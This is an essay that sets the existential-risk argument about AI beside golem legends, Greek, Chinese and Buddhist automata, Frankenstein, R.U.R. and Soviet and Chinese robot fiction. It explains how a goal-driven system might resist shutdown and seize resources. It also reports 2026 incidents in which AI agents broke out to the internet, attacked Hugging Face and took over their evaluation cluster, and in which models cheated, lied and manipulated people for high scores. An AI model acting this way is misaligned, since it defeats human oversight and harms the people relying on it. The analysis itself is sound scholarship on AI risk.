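# Cultural and religious stories of powerful non-human minds, and the existential-risk view of AI

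## The existential-risk view of AI and the claim that it is one culture's story

The existential-risk view of artificial intelligence (AI) holds that advanced AI could wipe out humanity or permanently destroy most of its future potential, and that reducing this danger deserves high priority. Its supporters include founders of modern AI research and people who run the companies that build AI. Religions and folk traditions have imagined powerful non-human minds for far longer, including gods, angels, jinn, the spirits of animals and rivers, and servants that a rabbi or craftsman brings to life. In many of those stories, the powerful being serves people, tests them or lives beside them, and humanity survives. Some philosophers, scholars of religion and AI ethicists have therefore asked how much of the fear of AI rests on evidence about machines, and how much on the way one culture imagines powerful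 minds.

### The definition and the argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term "existential risk", sorted dangers in *Existential Risks* (2002) by scope (how many people they threaten) and intensity (whether the victims can recover). A car theft is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that a bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A future in which people survive but never again decide anything important would also count, but a world war from which humanity recovers would not, however terrible. The definition covers any intelligent life that originates on Earth, and the Alignment Forum's entry *Existential risk* points out that "humanity" in this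 context does not mean the biological species.

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend, or what is good.

The standard argument starts from the claim that AI may overtake people. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives "a serious chance" of AI far smarter than humans within the coming decade, and points out that language models were barely coherent in 2019 but have since come to outscore experts with doctorates on science questions. The mechanism that worries people most is an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems that can do AI research help build better systems, which then do the research even faster.

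The next step in the argument is that intelligence does not guarantee good goals. In Bostrom's best-known illustration, a company builds a superintelligent system to run its paperclip factory and gives it one goal, to make as many paperclips as possible. The system plans brilliantly, but its ability to plan does not make it care about the people outside the factory. In a similar example in the 2002 paper, the makers ask a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Bostrom describes the mistake as raising a subgoal to the status of a supergoal.

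Almost any goal then gives the system a reason to gain resources and to avoid being switched off. More metal, money, energy and computing power mean more paperclips. An unplugged machine makes none, and a machine with new goals might make something else, so the plan that yields the most paperclips includes stopping people from unplugging the machine or changing its goals. Words such as "want" and "reason" are shorthand here for a tendency to pick actions that bring about an outcome; the argument doesn't require the system to be conscious or to hate anyone. Finally, people may not get a second try. If the system can outwit or overpower everyone who might stop it, a mistake in its goals becomes permanent. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, lists "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems" among the dangers of advanced AI.

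Critics dispute several steps in the argument. According to their opponents in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that superintelligence is a coherent prospect, and think that people can keep AI under control without solving alignment. The paperclip-maker is also unlike present AI systems. It has one fixed goal without limit, whereas they learn from human writing and ratings, and no engineer types a single goal into them.

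Paul Christiano, who co-invented the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, offers a version that does not need the fixed goal and replaces the paperclips with high scores. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that present training produces models that pursue high scores and that increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Much of the present dispute is about the further question of whether pursuing high scores would lead models to seek lasting power.

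### The dispute in late 2026

*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, calls most thinking about alignment and human-level AI before 2000 "extremely speculative". By late 2026 there were actual incidents to argue about. In July about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, reached the internet without authorisation and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, in what became known as the Hugging Face incident. Agents under test took over the computing cluster that ran their evaluation. Christiano thinks the episode followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover. It lacked two escalations: the agents did not come to see humans as obstacles, and they had no ambition to take over completely. The standard argument depends most on these two steps, so the incident supports the claim about grabbing resources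 much better than the claim about permanent loss of control. Olson (2026) reports in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* that in September OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic behaviour, most of them not known to have caused real-world harm.

On 28 September more than 20 researchers published a joint warning about the intelligence explosion. They included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, writing in a personal capacity. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that they warned a loss of control could, at the extreme, lead to the marginalisation or extinction of humanity. Part of their evidence is that, by Anthropic's own figures, the share of its research and development that AI did under only light supervision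 rose from 1% in March to 26% in August.

Their projection depends heavily on the returns to research effort, written *r*. When *r* is above 1, each gain in research capacity yields enough progress to make the next gain come faster. 董静 (Dong Jing), in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, gives the paper's central estimates as roughly 1.2 to 1.9. If full automation arrived and returns stayed in that range, both large assumptions, progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half. Olson notes that the paper calls the explosion far from certain, because scarce computing power, tasks that resist automation, diminishing returns or slow training runs could prevent it.

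Estimates of the probability of catastrophe are judgements, and they are not all for the same outcome or conditions. Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Hinton has estimated a 10–20% chance that AI wipes out humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence with current methods, cites a survey of AI researchers whose median was about 10%. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, chaired by Bengio and published before the summer's incidents, recorded wide disagreement among experts about loss of control.

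Other specialists rank other harms above extinction. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, formerly a safety specialist at OpenAI, objects that people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence, and she worries more about unreliable models in nuclear operations. Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă* reports her view from a WIRED panel, where others named engineered pathogens, cyberattacks and lost jobs. TVW quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the biggest danger is captured and centralised control of AI, because all the information people receive will come through AI. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) had already grouped such objections under "Something Else Takes Priority" and replied that safety work is not an either-or matter. That reply is easier to accept for research than for legislation,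 where attention is scarce. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, though they could have many reasons for this besides extinction.

### Narratives, framings and endings

The paperclip-maker illustrates an argument, but it is also a narrative, meaning a story, fictional or not, that links events, agents and an outcome. A narrative tends to persuade as a whole, whereas readers can test an argument's premises one at a time. Critics therefore suspect that the story has persuaded people where the premises could not.

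Framing means presenting an issue so that some causes, dangers and remedies stand out more than others. For example, two writers on AI have drawn opposite lessons from the extinction of the dinosaurs. Bostrom (2006), in *Dinosaurs, Dodos, Humans?*, starts from the estimate that 99.9% of all species that ever lived are extinct, and asks when humans will join them. Younas (2025), in *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*, takes the same history as a reminder that powerful forms of life can come and go without a moral apocalypse. Both accept that the dinosaurs died out, but Bostrom treats readers as members of a species that could meet the same end, while Younas treats them as observers of an extinction long past.

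Eschatology is a religion's teaching about the end of the world or of history. The word "apocalypse" comes from the Greek for an unveiling, and in religious studies it means a revealed ending in which a better world replaces the present one. Newspapers use it to mean destruction alone, as Brown (2026) does in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. The distinction matters to anyone who suspects that the existential-risk view is really a religious one, because no better world follows in the scenario where an AI destroys humanity to make paperclips.

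### Three claims in one objection

Critics say the existential-risk view of AI is one culture's story, which grew out of Western religion, philosophy and science fiction. They say other traditions picture powerful non-human minds as servants, trials, kin or fellow beings, and so give people reason to fear AI less and govern it differently.

This objection treats three separate claims as one: that traditions differ, that the difference changes how people judge AI, and that the difference bears on what is true or right. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the other two.

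Scholars can test the description against texts, histories and fieldwork. The Global AI Narratives project ran from 2018 to 2022 and led to the book *Imagining AI*, according to CFI, the Cambridge research centre behind it. CFI says the book's 25 chapters each cover one region or culture and range from ancient philosophy to science fiction and policy papers. The main hazard in such work is selective quotation, since every large tradition has both frightening and gentle stories and a scholar looking for a contrast can choose among them.

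People well outside the West also fear AI. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) has three co-authors at Tsinghua University in Beijing. In South Korea, OhmyNews' *인류 지능 넘어선 AI, 우리는 '사육장의 소' 신세 될까* compares humanity's possible future to that of penned cattle, whose date of slaughter depends on financial markets that no one could explain to them. These cases do not refute the claim that the view is one culture's story, since a researcher in Beijing may have read the same books and seen the same films as one in California. But they do make "Western" a poor label for the people who hold the view.

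Comparing myths cannot establish that they influence how people judge AI, because influence is a causal claim. Surveys can show that people in different countries judge AI differently, but differences in wealth, government or experience with machines could also explain this. Experiments can test influence more directly by giving randomly chosen groups different stories and then comparing their judgements. They are still a weak test of a tradition's influence, because participants spend only a few minutes with a story instead of growing up with it.

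Evaluating the view takes argument, and there are two separate questions. The first is whether the danger is real. Whether a system will resist being switched off depends on how people build and train it, and a belief can be true wherever it came from. Stories could still matter here if AI systems learn behaviour from the stories in their training data, which researchers can test on the systems themselves. If people would have held the belief whatever the evidence, its cultural origin can lower one's trust in them, but it doesn't show that their premises are false. The essay *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* lays out the case in numbered steps and asks doubters which premise they reject. Someone who objects only that other cultures tell the story differently has not yet identified a faulty premise. The essay also argues that even a 1% chance that people will develop,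 within a decade, a technology they cannot be confident of surviving is enough to call for urgent research and precautions.

Bostrom's 2002 paper gives another reason for caution about learning from tradition. Cultures learned to cope with danger by trial and error, through repeated plagues, wars and earthquakes, but no society has lived through an existential disaster and passed on the lesson. If that is right, traditions in which powerful beings come and go harmlessly and Western tales of machines that destroy their makers are equally poor evidence of whether AI will be harmless.

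Traditions have much more to contribute on the other question, which is who must answer for the danger and which losses count. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that genocide is by definition not an existential risk on Bostrom's grid, since it destroys one people and spares the species. Bostrom does class genocide as terminal for its victims, but he also writes that, for humankind as a whole, even the worst catastrophes so far are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". No measurement requires anyone to judge losses from the standpoint of humankind as a whole. A person whose ethics begins with a particular people, or with duties to ancestors and land, can reject that standpoint and still accept every technical premise about AI.

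### Five questions for comparing stories

Five questions help to compare the assumptions about powerful minds in scriptures, folk tales and risk analyses, which have little in common on the surface.

| Question | Answer in the existential-risk view |
| --- | --- |
| Where does the mind come from? | People build it, mostly in companies, by methods whose results they do not fully understand. |
| What does it want? | Whatever its training produced, which may differ from what its makers intended, and with that resources and continued operation. |
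| Who answers for it? | The developers, and the governments that permit or restrain them. |
| What stops it? | Precautions that people take in advance. Once it outmatches them, perhaps nothing does. |
| Does the world survive? | The planet may. Humanity, or its power to shape its own future, may not, and the loss is permanent. |

Supporters of the view agree most about the machine's origin and least about what could stop it. The September paper calls for mandatory incident reporting, independent evaluators and ways to pause certain AI work. Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down now so that they can brake later, and he spends part of his lectures explaining why "just shut it down" is harder than it sounds. All these measures depend on people acting in time. The view includes no creator with authority over the machine and no set time when the machine's power ends.

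The endings in the existential-risk view also vary more than the paperclip example suggests. Bostrom calls a sudden extinction a "bang" and a civilisation that outgrows humanity and slowly loses the things people value a "whimper". Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in November of a "handover" of society to AI, which could happen without anyone being killed.

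## Stories of beings that people made

In stories about made beings, as in the existential-risk view of AI, the powerful mind exists because somebody chose to build it. If only one culture feared such beings, most of the frightening stories should come from that culture. The golem, a clay man whom a rabbi brings to life with Hebrew letters, is a good first test because written versions of the story run from the Talmud to the present and scholars can date most of them.

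### The golem, version by version

The oldest version of the golem story is in the Babylonian Talmud, a collection of rabbinic law and lore from late antiquity (tractate Sanhedrin, 65b). The passage is 23 words long in Aramaic, according to *The Golem and the Limits of Artifice* in The New Atlantis. In the translation in Posen Library's *The Righteous Create Beings* (2025), the sage Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira. Zeira speaks to the man, who doesn't answer. Zeira concludes that a colleague made him and tells him to return to his dust. The man wants nothing and threatens nobody, and Zeira gives no reason for the command that ends him.

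Later readers attached great importance to the man's silence. A prayer-book commentary of 1560, excerpted in the online library Sefaria, holds that people can make a creature but only God can give it speech. *The Golem in the age of artificial intelligence* (Vudka, 2020) likens this barrier to the Turing test, which checks whether a machine can use language as a person does. If the barrier is speech, chatbots have been past it for some years.

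For medieval Jewish mystics, making a golem was a religious exercise. *Brave New Golems*, in the Jewish Review of Books, reports that the historian Gershom Scholem thought the ritual let them contemplate God's creative power, and that the golem dissolved into dust as soon as it existed. Nobody kept it as a servant, so there was no risk of losing control of it. In one text, though, the made man gives a warning. The sages write *emet* ("truth") on his forehead, and he begs them never to repeat the experiment. They then rub out the first letter, aleph, which leaves *met* ("dead"), and he turns to ashes.

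Written stories of a dangerous golem begin in seventeenth-century Poland. Culture.pl's *On The Trail of the Polish Golem* translates a 1674 letter by Christoph Arnold, a Christian folklorist, who had heard that Polish Jews made clay men to do the housework. The figure starts small but grows every day until it threatens everyone in the house, so they have to erase the aleph on its forehead before it gets too big. A Rabbi Elias waited so long that he could no longer reach his golem's forehead. He ordered it to take off his boots, and when it bent down he erased the aleph. The golem turned back to mud, which fell on the rabbi and crushed him.

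Rabbi Elias was a real person, Elijah of Chelm, who died in 1583, about ninety years before Arnold wrote. According to the encyclopaedia entry at the Jewish Virtual Library, the motif of the golem as a servant with dangerous natural powers first appears in the legends about him. His descendant, Rabbi Jacob Emden, who died in 1776, told the family's version. In the translation in *Did a Disciple of the Maharal Create a Golem?* (Leiman, 2007), Elijah saw the golem growing and feared that it would destroy the universe, so he pulled God's name from its forehead, and the golem scarred his face as he did so. Emden's story of a maker who fears his creation is older than *Frankenstein*, but he mentions the danger to the universe in only a single clause of an aside, and he doesn't explain how a clay servant could destroy it.

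The golem of Prague came later still. Its supposed maker, Rabbi Judah Loew, died in 1609, but neither he nor his disciples mention it. *Golem Revival* (Leviant, 2008) dates the first stories about it to the early nineteenth century. In those stories it fetches water and chops wood. In a version that Leopold Weisel published in 1847, Loew forgets one Friday to take the name of God out of the golem's mouth before the Sabbath, and the golem rampages until Loew removes the name. The heroic golem, who protects the Jews of Prague from the accusation that they murder Christians for their blood, comes from a 1909 book by Yudl Rosenberg, a Warsaw rabbi. Rosenberg passed the book off as an old manuscript by Loew's son-in-law. *The Adventure of the Maharal of Prague in London* (Leiman, 2002) calls the book a literary hoax.

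According to The New Atlantis, even Rosenberg's book only hints at a golem out of control, and the full runaway plot comes from works such as Paul Wegener's 1920 film and H. Leivick's 1921 play. However, Weisel's version shows that a rampage was in print well before either. In some modern versions the golem falls in love, is rejected and turns violent, a plot in which the curator Emily Bilski suspects the influence of *Frankenstein*. *Digital Golem, Modern Fears* (2026) summarises Isaac Bashevis Singer's 1969 novel, in which the rabbi's wife has the golem dig for treasure, a task outside his purpose. He then grows out of control and begins to have human desires.

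Vudka writes that in most stories the golem becomes independent of its masters and wreaks havoc, but given these dates, that fairly describes only the modern stories. Rosen, in *Autonomy, Automatons, Golems, and Dybbuks*, draws the opposite lesson from the legend, that a golem's existence is always conditional and revocable and that people must stay in control of it at all times. His main evidence is Rava's man, who does fit this lesson. Elijah of Chelm also unmade his golem, but doing so injured his face in one version and killed him in the other.

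### Automata from Greece, China and Buddhist Asia

Greek myth has two famous artificial beings, though a god made them. Talos is a bronze giant who runs round Crete and throws rocks at strange ships. According to some accounts in the handbook of myths attributed to Apollodorus, the smith-god Hephaestus gave him to King Minos, and the sorceress Medea killed him by promising to make him immortal and then pulling out the nail that sealed his only vein. The people he endangers are those his owner wants to keep out. The only hint that he has a will of his own is that Medea's offer tempts him.

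In Hesiod's *Works and Days*, from about 700 BC, Zeus punishes humanity for the theft of fire by having Hephaestus shape a woman, Pandora, from earth and water. The other gods give her charm and deceit. She opens a jar that releases disease and hard labour into the world, and people survive but are permanently worse off. Pandora works exactly as Zeus intended, so in present terms the story is about a hostile maker and has little to do with a loss of control.

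The best-known Chinese automaton appears in the *Liezi*, a Daoist book that most scholars date, in its present form, to around the fourth century AD. A craftsman, Yan Shi, shows King Mu a figure that walks, sings and dances so well that the king takes it for a man. Then it winks at the ladies of the court. The furious king is about to have Yan Shi executed, and the craftsman saves himself by taking the figure apart to show that it is only leather, wood, glue and paint. When the king removes the heart, the figure cannot speak; without the liver it cannot see, and without the kidneys it cannot walk. He is delighted, and asks whether human skill can really equal that of the Creator. The story contains a machine that does something embarrassing and apparently unplanned, and a ruler who holds its maker responsible within seconds. Nobody concludes that such machines are dangerous. (Some scholars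 think that the compiler adapted a Buddhist tale from India, so even this may not be a purely Chinese story.)

The *Lokapannatti*, a Pali Buddhist text of the eleventh or twelfth century, contains a legend about deadly machines, which the historian Adrienne Mayor retells in *Gods and Robots* (2018). King Ajatasattu buries the Buddha's relics in an underground chamber and sets mechanical warriors to guard them. The technology comes from "Roma", the Greco-Roman world, where machines pursue and kill any engineer who tries to leave with its secrets. A man from India smuggles the plans out by sewing them into his thigh, and his son uses them to build the guards. Two centuries later the emperor Ashoka finds the chamber and has to fight the guards, which are still following Ajatasattu's orders. In one version a god disables them by shooting arrows into their bolts. In another the engineer's son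 explains how they work, and Ashoka takes command of them.

The relic guards' orders outlive the man who gave them, a problem that the golem stories mostly lack. The guards don't rebel against anyone, but they are dangerous to Ashoka, a pious Buddhist with every reason to visit the relics, because nobody is left who can tell them that the situation has changed.

### *Frankenstein* and *R.U.R.*

In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), a student named Victor Frankenstein brings a creature to life and abandons it at once because it disgusts him. The creature learns to speak by watching a family through a gap in the wall, reads Milton, and looks for company. It begins to kill only after everyone it approaches has driven it off, and it tells Victor that misery made it a fiend. Much of the novel is therefore about Victor's failure to care for the creature he made. Popular retellings tend to drop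 this theme and focus on the scientist who meddled.

*Frankenstein* also includes an argument about existential risk. The creature asks for a mate and promises to take her to the wilds of South America. Victor starts work, then considers that the two might have children who could threaten "the very existence of the species of man". He asks whether he has any right to impose this danger on all later generations for the sake of his own peace, and tears the second creature apart. His reasoning concerns reproduction, an irreversible outcome and people who cannot consent to the risk. The first creature takes revenge on his family and friends, and the novel never shows whether he was right about the danger.

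In Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, the company Rossum's Universal Robots makes artificial workers from a synthetic living substance and sells them by the thousand. (The word "robot" comes from the Czech *robota*, forced labour.) People stop working and then stop having children, while governments buy Robots as soldiers. After one of the company's scientists makes some Robots more like humans, the Robots revolt and kill everyone except a builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands. Under siege, the managers argue over who is to blame. The scientist confesses to altering the Robots, while the commercial director blames demand, saying that everybody wanted cheap labour and so nobody in particular chose the result. In the last scene two Robots fall in love, and the builder sends them out as a new Adam and Eve.

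| Being | Where does it come from? | What does it want? | Who answers for it? | What stops it? | Does the world survive? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rava's man | A sage | Nothing | Its maker, by implication | A spoken command | Yes |
| Chelm golem | A rabbi, for housework | To obey, while it grows | The rabbi, with his body | Removing a letter or God's name | Yes, though its maker feared otherwise |
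| Prague golem | Rabbi Loew, for chores and later for defence | To obey; in late versions, love | Rabbi Loew | Removing God's name | Yes |
| Talos | Hephaestus, in some versions | To guard Crete, and perhaps to live for ever | King Minos, his owner | Pulling out a nail | Yes |
| Pandora | Hephaestus, on Zeus's orders | To deceive, as the gods made her | Nobody; Zeus intends the harm | Nothing | Yes, permanently worse off |
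| Yan Shi's automaton | A craftsman | To perform | The craftsman, nearly with his life | Taking it apart | Yes |
| Relic guards | An engineer working for a king | To keep intruders out | The king, who is long dead | A god, or someone who knows the mechanism | Yes |
| Frankenstein's creature | A student | Company, then revenge | Victor, who avoids it | Nobody; it promises to burn itself | Yes |
| Čapek's Robots | A company | Nothing at first, then power | The managers, who disagree | Nothing in time | Humanity doesn't; the Robots may |

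Danger is common in these stories, whatever culture they come from. Rava's man is harmless and Yan Shi's automaton endangers only Yan Shi, but the other seven can injure or kill, including the machines in the Buddhist legend. Rebellion is much rarer. It occurs in *Frankenstein*, *R.U.R.*, and the golem stories that came after *Frankenstein*, and it ends humanity only in *R.U.R.*

So fear of made beings isn't only Western, although fear that they will rise up and replace us may be. These nine stories can't settle this, because they are the ones modern writers like to compare, not a random sample. The dates also fit a different explanation, that the fear of being replaced comes from industrialisation at least as much as from Western culture. No premodern story here, from any tradition, describes made beings overthrowing humanity. The one story that does is about mass production, wage labour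 and a world war that had ended two years earlier.

### The golem at the well and the paperclip-maker

One golem story closely resembles the paperclip example. In Jewish Magazine's *The Golem and the Passover Connection*, Rabbi Loew's wife, worn out by preparing for Passover, has the golem carry water from the well to a barrel in the kitchen. Nobody tells it to stop, and The Jewish Press (2014) describes the result as a terrible flood.

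The Jewish Press also repeats a report that Goethe got the idea for *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, his ballad about an enchanted broom that keeps fetching water, from hearing about the golem in Prague. This is doubtful because Goethe wrote the ballad in 1797, before any known account of a golem in Prague, and the satirist Lucian had told the same story in the second century, with an Egyptian magician and a pestle instead of a broom. A chapter of Rosenberg's 1909 book, now in English as *The golem and the wondrous deeds of the Maharal of Prague*, tells the golem version. It seems more likely that the golem story took its plot from the broom story.

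The flood happens because the rabbi's wife wants a full barrel and a dry floor, but her order mentions only the water. She leaves out the rest because any human servant would know it. Each bucket that the golem empties onto the kitchen floor correctly follows the order, just as each extra paperclip is a success by the factory's measure. Atlanta Jewish Times' *Is Artificial Intelligence the New ‘Golem’?* accordingly offers a golem without common sense as an example of the alignment problem. The order also doesn't specify when the task is complete, so it gives the golem no reason to stop.

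The golem obeys as literally as the paperclip-maker, but it is less intelligent and does not plan. It knows only one way to get water, which is to carry it from the well in a bucket, so the flood rises slowly enough for the household to notice. A system that was much better than people at fetching water would dig a channel from the river. It would also predict that the rabbi was going to interfere and take steps to prevent that, such as barring the kitchen door, which the golem never does.

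The legend also differs from the AI case in how the problem could be fixed. A more careful instruction, such as "Fill the barrel and then stop", would have saved the kitchen. Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a limit of this kind might not hold back a powerful optimiser. A system whose goal is to make exactly a million paperclips can never be completely certain that it has made them, so it could always use more resources to count them again. Whether real systems would behave this way depends on the weight they give to tiny chances of error, and today's models do not obviously give them that much weight. Still, the difference matters to anyone who takes comfort from how easily the golem's instruction could have been fixed.

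Last, Loew can unmake his golem by removing a word. The Chelm story is closer to the worry about AI, because the golem grows until its maker can't reach the word, and unmaking it late is nearly as dangerous as leaving it alone. Even so, the rabbi gets the golem to kneel by telling it to take off his boots, and a machine that understood the trick would not have knelt.

Culture.pl has another story, about a golem in Drahichyn, in what is now Belarus, in 1800. The golem lit the stoves on the Sabbath, when Jewish law forbids Jews to light fires, and its master gave the orders a day ahead so that he wouldn't break the law himself. One day he made a mistake in the order, and the golem burned down the town. This version appears in no other branch of the legend, so it is poor evidence of what Jews in general thought about golems. But it illustrates well the engineering problem of having to specify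 everything in advance, without being able to correct the machine while it runs.

### Wiener, Scholem and King Midas

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), wrote about that problem in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964). He argues that people normally get what they want by checking their progress and turning back if something goes wrong. If the checking happens inside a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished, a badly stated wish becomes much more dangerous. He says he would hate to ride in the first self-steering car unless it had a handle he could grab if he saw the car heading for a tree.

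Wiener's book contains very little about the golem, as The New Atlantis points out. Vudka quotes its best-known line on the subject, in which Wiener calls the machine "the modern counterpart of the Golem of the Rabbi of Prague". Wiener also writes as if Loew had claimed to have made a golem, which no source from Loew's lifetime supports. He draws his argument mainly from *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* and W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw". In Jacobs's story, an English couple wish on a magic talisman for £200, and a man from their son's factory arrives to say that the son has died in an accident and that the company offers £200 in sympathy. Wiener concludes that magic grants wishes literally and gives you "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for", and he expects the same of machines that learn.

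Wiener chose Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw" because the couple in it have no sorcerer to rescue them. In Goethe's poem, the apprentice chops the broom in two and gets twice the water, but the sorcerer comes home and puts everything right, which Wiener regards as a cheat. His real fear in 1964 was that two governments would let learning machines decide when to fire nuclear weapons, and they would have no sorcerer either. He warns that a machine that learns to win a war game will pursue victory as the rules define it, even if that means exterminating its own side, unless somebody has included survival in the definition.

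Wiener also directly addresses two of the five questions, what stops the machine and who answers for it. He thinks fail-safe devices work against dangers that engineers already understand, but are of little use against a danger nobody has recognised, such as a remote one that would exterminate the human race. On responsibility, he describes the "gadget worshipper", who likes machines partly because they let him place the responsibility for a terrible decision somewhere else.

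Scholem's comparison was more cheerful and used the golem itself. When the Weizmann Institute in Israel built a new computer, he proposed naming it Golem Aleph, or Golem Number One, and its builder agreed on condition that Scholem come and explain why. According to the National Library of Israel's *The Maharal’s Robot*, he told the audience on 17 June 1965 that the old golem ran on the 22 letters of the Hebrew alphabet and the new one on two symbols, zero and one, a change he called progress. He also said that the old golem grew, while computers would shrink. He doubted that the old golem could correct its mistakes, but the new one seemed able to learn and improve, and he congratulated its makers on that. He ended with a request to the golem and its creator: "develop peacefully and don't destroy the world".

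Scholem counted learning as the new golem's advantage over the old one, a year after Wiener had named learning as the reason to worry. The existential-risk view follows Wiener on this point. Scholem was giving a humorous speech at a party, and it should not be read as a forecast.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the failure that Wiener described the "King Midas problem", after the Greek myth. Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold and gets exactly that, so his food and drink turn to gold too. Russell argues that people are bad at stating what they want completely and correctly, so if a machine is designed to pursue a stated objective with great skill, its design makes it dangerous even when it works well. He proposes building machines that remain uncertain about what people want. Such a machine has a reason to ask before acting and to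 let people switch it off, because an attempt to switch it off is a sign that it has probably misunderstood them.

In Ovid's version, the one most readers know, Midas repents, and the god who granted the wish tells him to wash it off in a river. Russell uses only the first half of the myth because the problem he describes has no such remedy. The myth also shows that his argument has little to do with rebellion, since the story has no creature, only a wish and a power that carries it out. This step of the argument most resembles tales about wishes, which people tell almost everywhere. Critics who trace the existential-risk view to films about robot uprisings are therefore looking at the wrong stories, at least for this step.

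### Hopes and fears in English-language works

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal of Cambridge went beyond hand-picked examples in *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (2019), a survey of about 300 works, both fictional and non-fictional. They sorted what they found into four pairs, in each of which a hope has a matching fear:

| Hope | Matching fear |
| --- | --- |
| Immortality: AI lets people live much longer | Inhumanity: they lose their identity in the process |
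| Ease: AI frees people from work | Obsolescence: nobody needs them any more |
| Gratification: AI fulfils people's desires | Alienation: people no longer need one another |
| Dominance: AI gives its owners power over others | Uprising: it turns that power against them |

They argue that loss of control is usually what turns a hope into the corresponding fear. *R.U.R.* alone contains most of the hopes and fears in the table. The Robots bring ease, people become obsolete and stop having children, governments use the Robots to dominate their enemies, and the Robots rise up.

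The survey is useful against a lazy version of the critics' claim, in which the West simply fears AI. English-language writers turn out to want a great deal from intelligent machines, and what they fear is often the same wish gone wrong. Isaac Asimov, probably the most influential robot writer in English, invented his Three Laws of Robotics because he was tired of stories in which the robot destroys its maker. (A robot may not harm a human; it must obey humans unless that would harm one; and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two.)

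The survey covers only works from the English-speaking West, so it can't show that other cultures imagine AI differently. The 300 works aren't a random sample, so they don't show how common each fear is. The researchers also chose the categories themselves. Someone who started from the Midas story might have added a pair for wishes granted too literally, which don't fit any of the four pairs very well.

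### Soviet and Chinese robots

Anatoly Dneprov's Soviet science fiction story "Crabs on the Island" (1958) is one of the closest matches to the paperclip-maker, and it is decades older. An inventor releases a small metal crab on a deserted island, where it eats metal and uses it to build copies of itself. When the metal runs short, the crabs begin to eat one another. The inventor wants this because he is working on a weapon and expects the competition to breed a better one, but it breeds larger crabs instead. At the end, a giant crab hunts down the inventor for the metal in his teeth.

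The crabs treat their maker as raw material, as the paperclip factory would, without any grudge or wish to rule. They come to do this through a kind of selection that nobody fully directs, which is closer to how engineers train AI today than a single typed command is. Dneprov's story differs from the existential-risk view in scale, because the disaster is confined to an island, and in where it places blame. The inventor has a foreign name and a military purpose, and a Soviet reader in 1958 would easily have seen whose society was at fault.

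Other Soviet robots are friendly. In *The Adventures of Elektronik*, a 1979 children's television film, a robot boy runs away from the professor who built him because he wants to become a real human. He changes places with a schoolboy and falls in with criminals who exploit him before his friends get him back. Like Frankenstein's creature, he escapes his maker's control, but the film treats this as part of growing up.

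Chinese writers have also worried about obedience. In a 1981 story by Wei Yahua, known in English as "Conjugal Happiness in the Arms of Morpheus", a man marries a robot who does whatever he tells her, and her obedience helps to ruin him. Like the golem at the well, she is dangerous because she never objects.

In Shuang Chimu's "The Rooster Prince", robots have three laws that require them to observe and obey propriety, according to *Toward a pluralism of perspectives on AI* (Ho and Hoang, 2024), a review of *Imagining AI* that has not been peer reviewed. "Propriety" is the usual English translation of *li*, the Confucian term for ritual and proper conduct between people in particular roles. Asimov's laws forbid certain outcomes regardless of who is involved, whereas a law of propriety would require a robot to consider what it owes a particular person, given their relationship and the occasion.

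A robot with a sense of propriety would have noticed the water on the kitchen floor and stopped. That makes propriety an attractive value to give such a machine, but somebody would still have to work out how to instill it, and Wiener's warning about badly stated wishes applies to Confucian wishes too. The story also draws on more than one tradition. Its three laws follow Asimov's example, and it shares its title with a Hasidic tale by Rabbi Nachman of Breslov about a prince who believes that he is a rooster.

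## Scriptural stories of powerful beings that people did not make

Most powerful beings in scripture come from God, the gods or a time before humans, unlike golems and robots, which people make. In a preprint on AI ethics, Younas, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argues that many traditions describe such beings without alarm. In Younas's account, the beings appear, live among humans, serve some function and then change, withdraw or vanish, and they never endanger humanity as a whole. People in these traditions treat the arrival of such beings as a moral test or a renewal, while people who hold the existential-risk view see it as a possible catastrophe.

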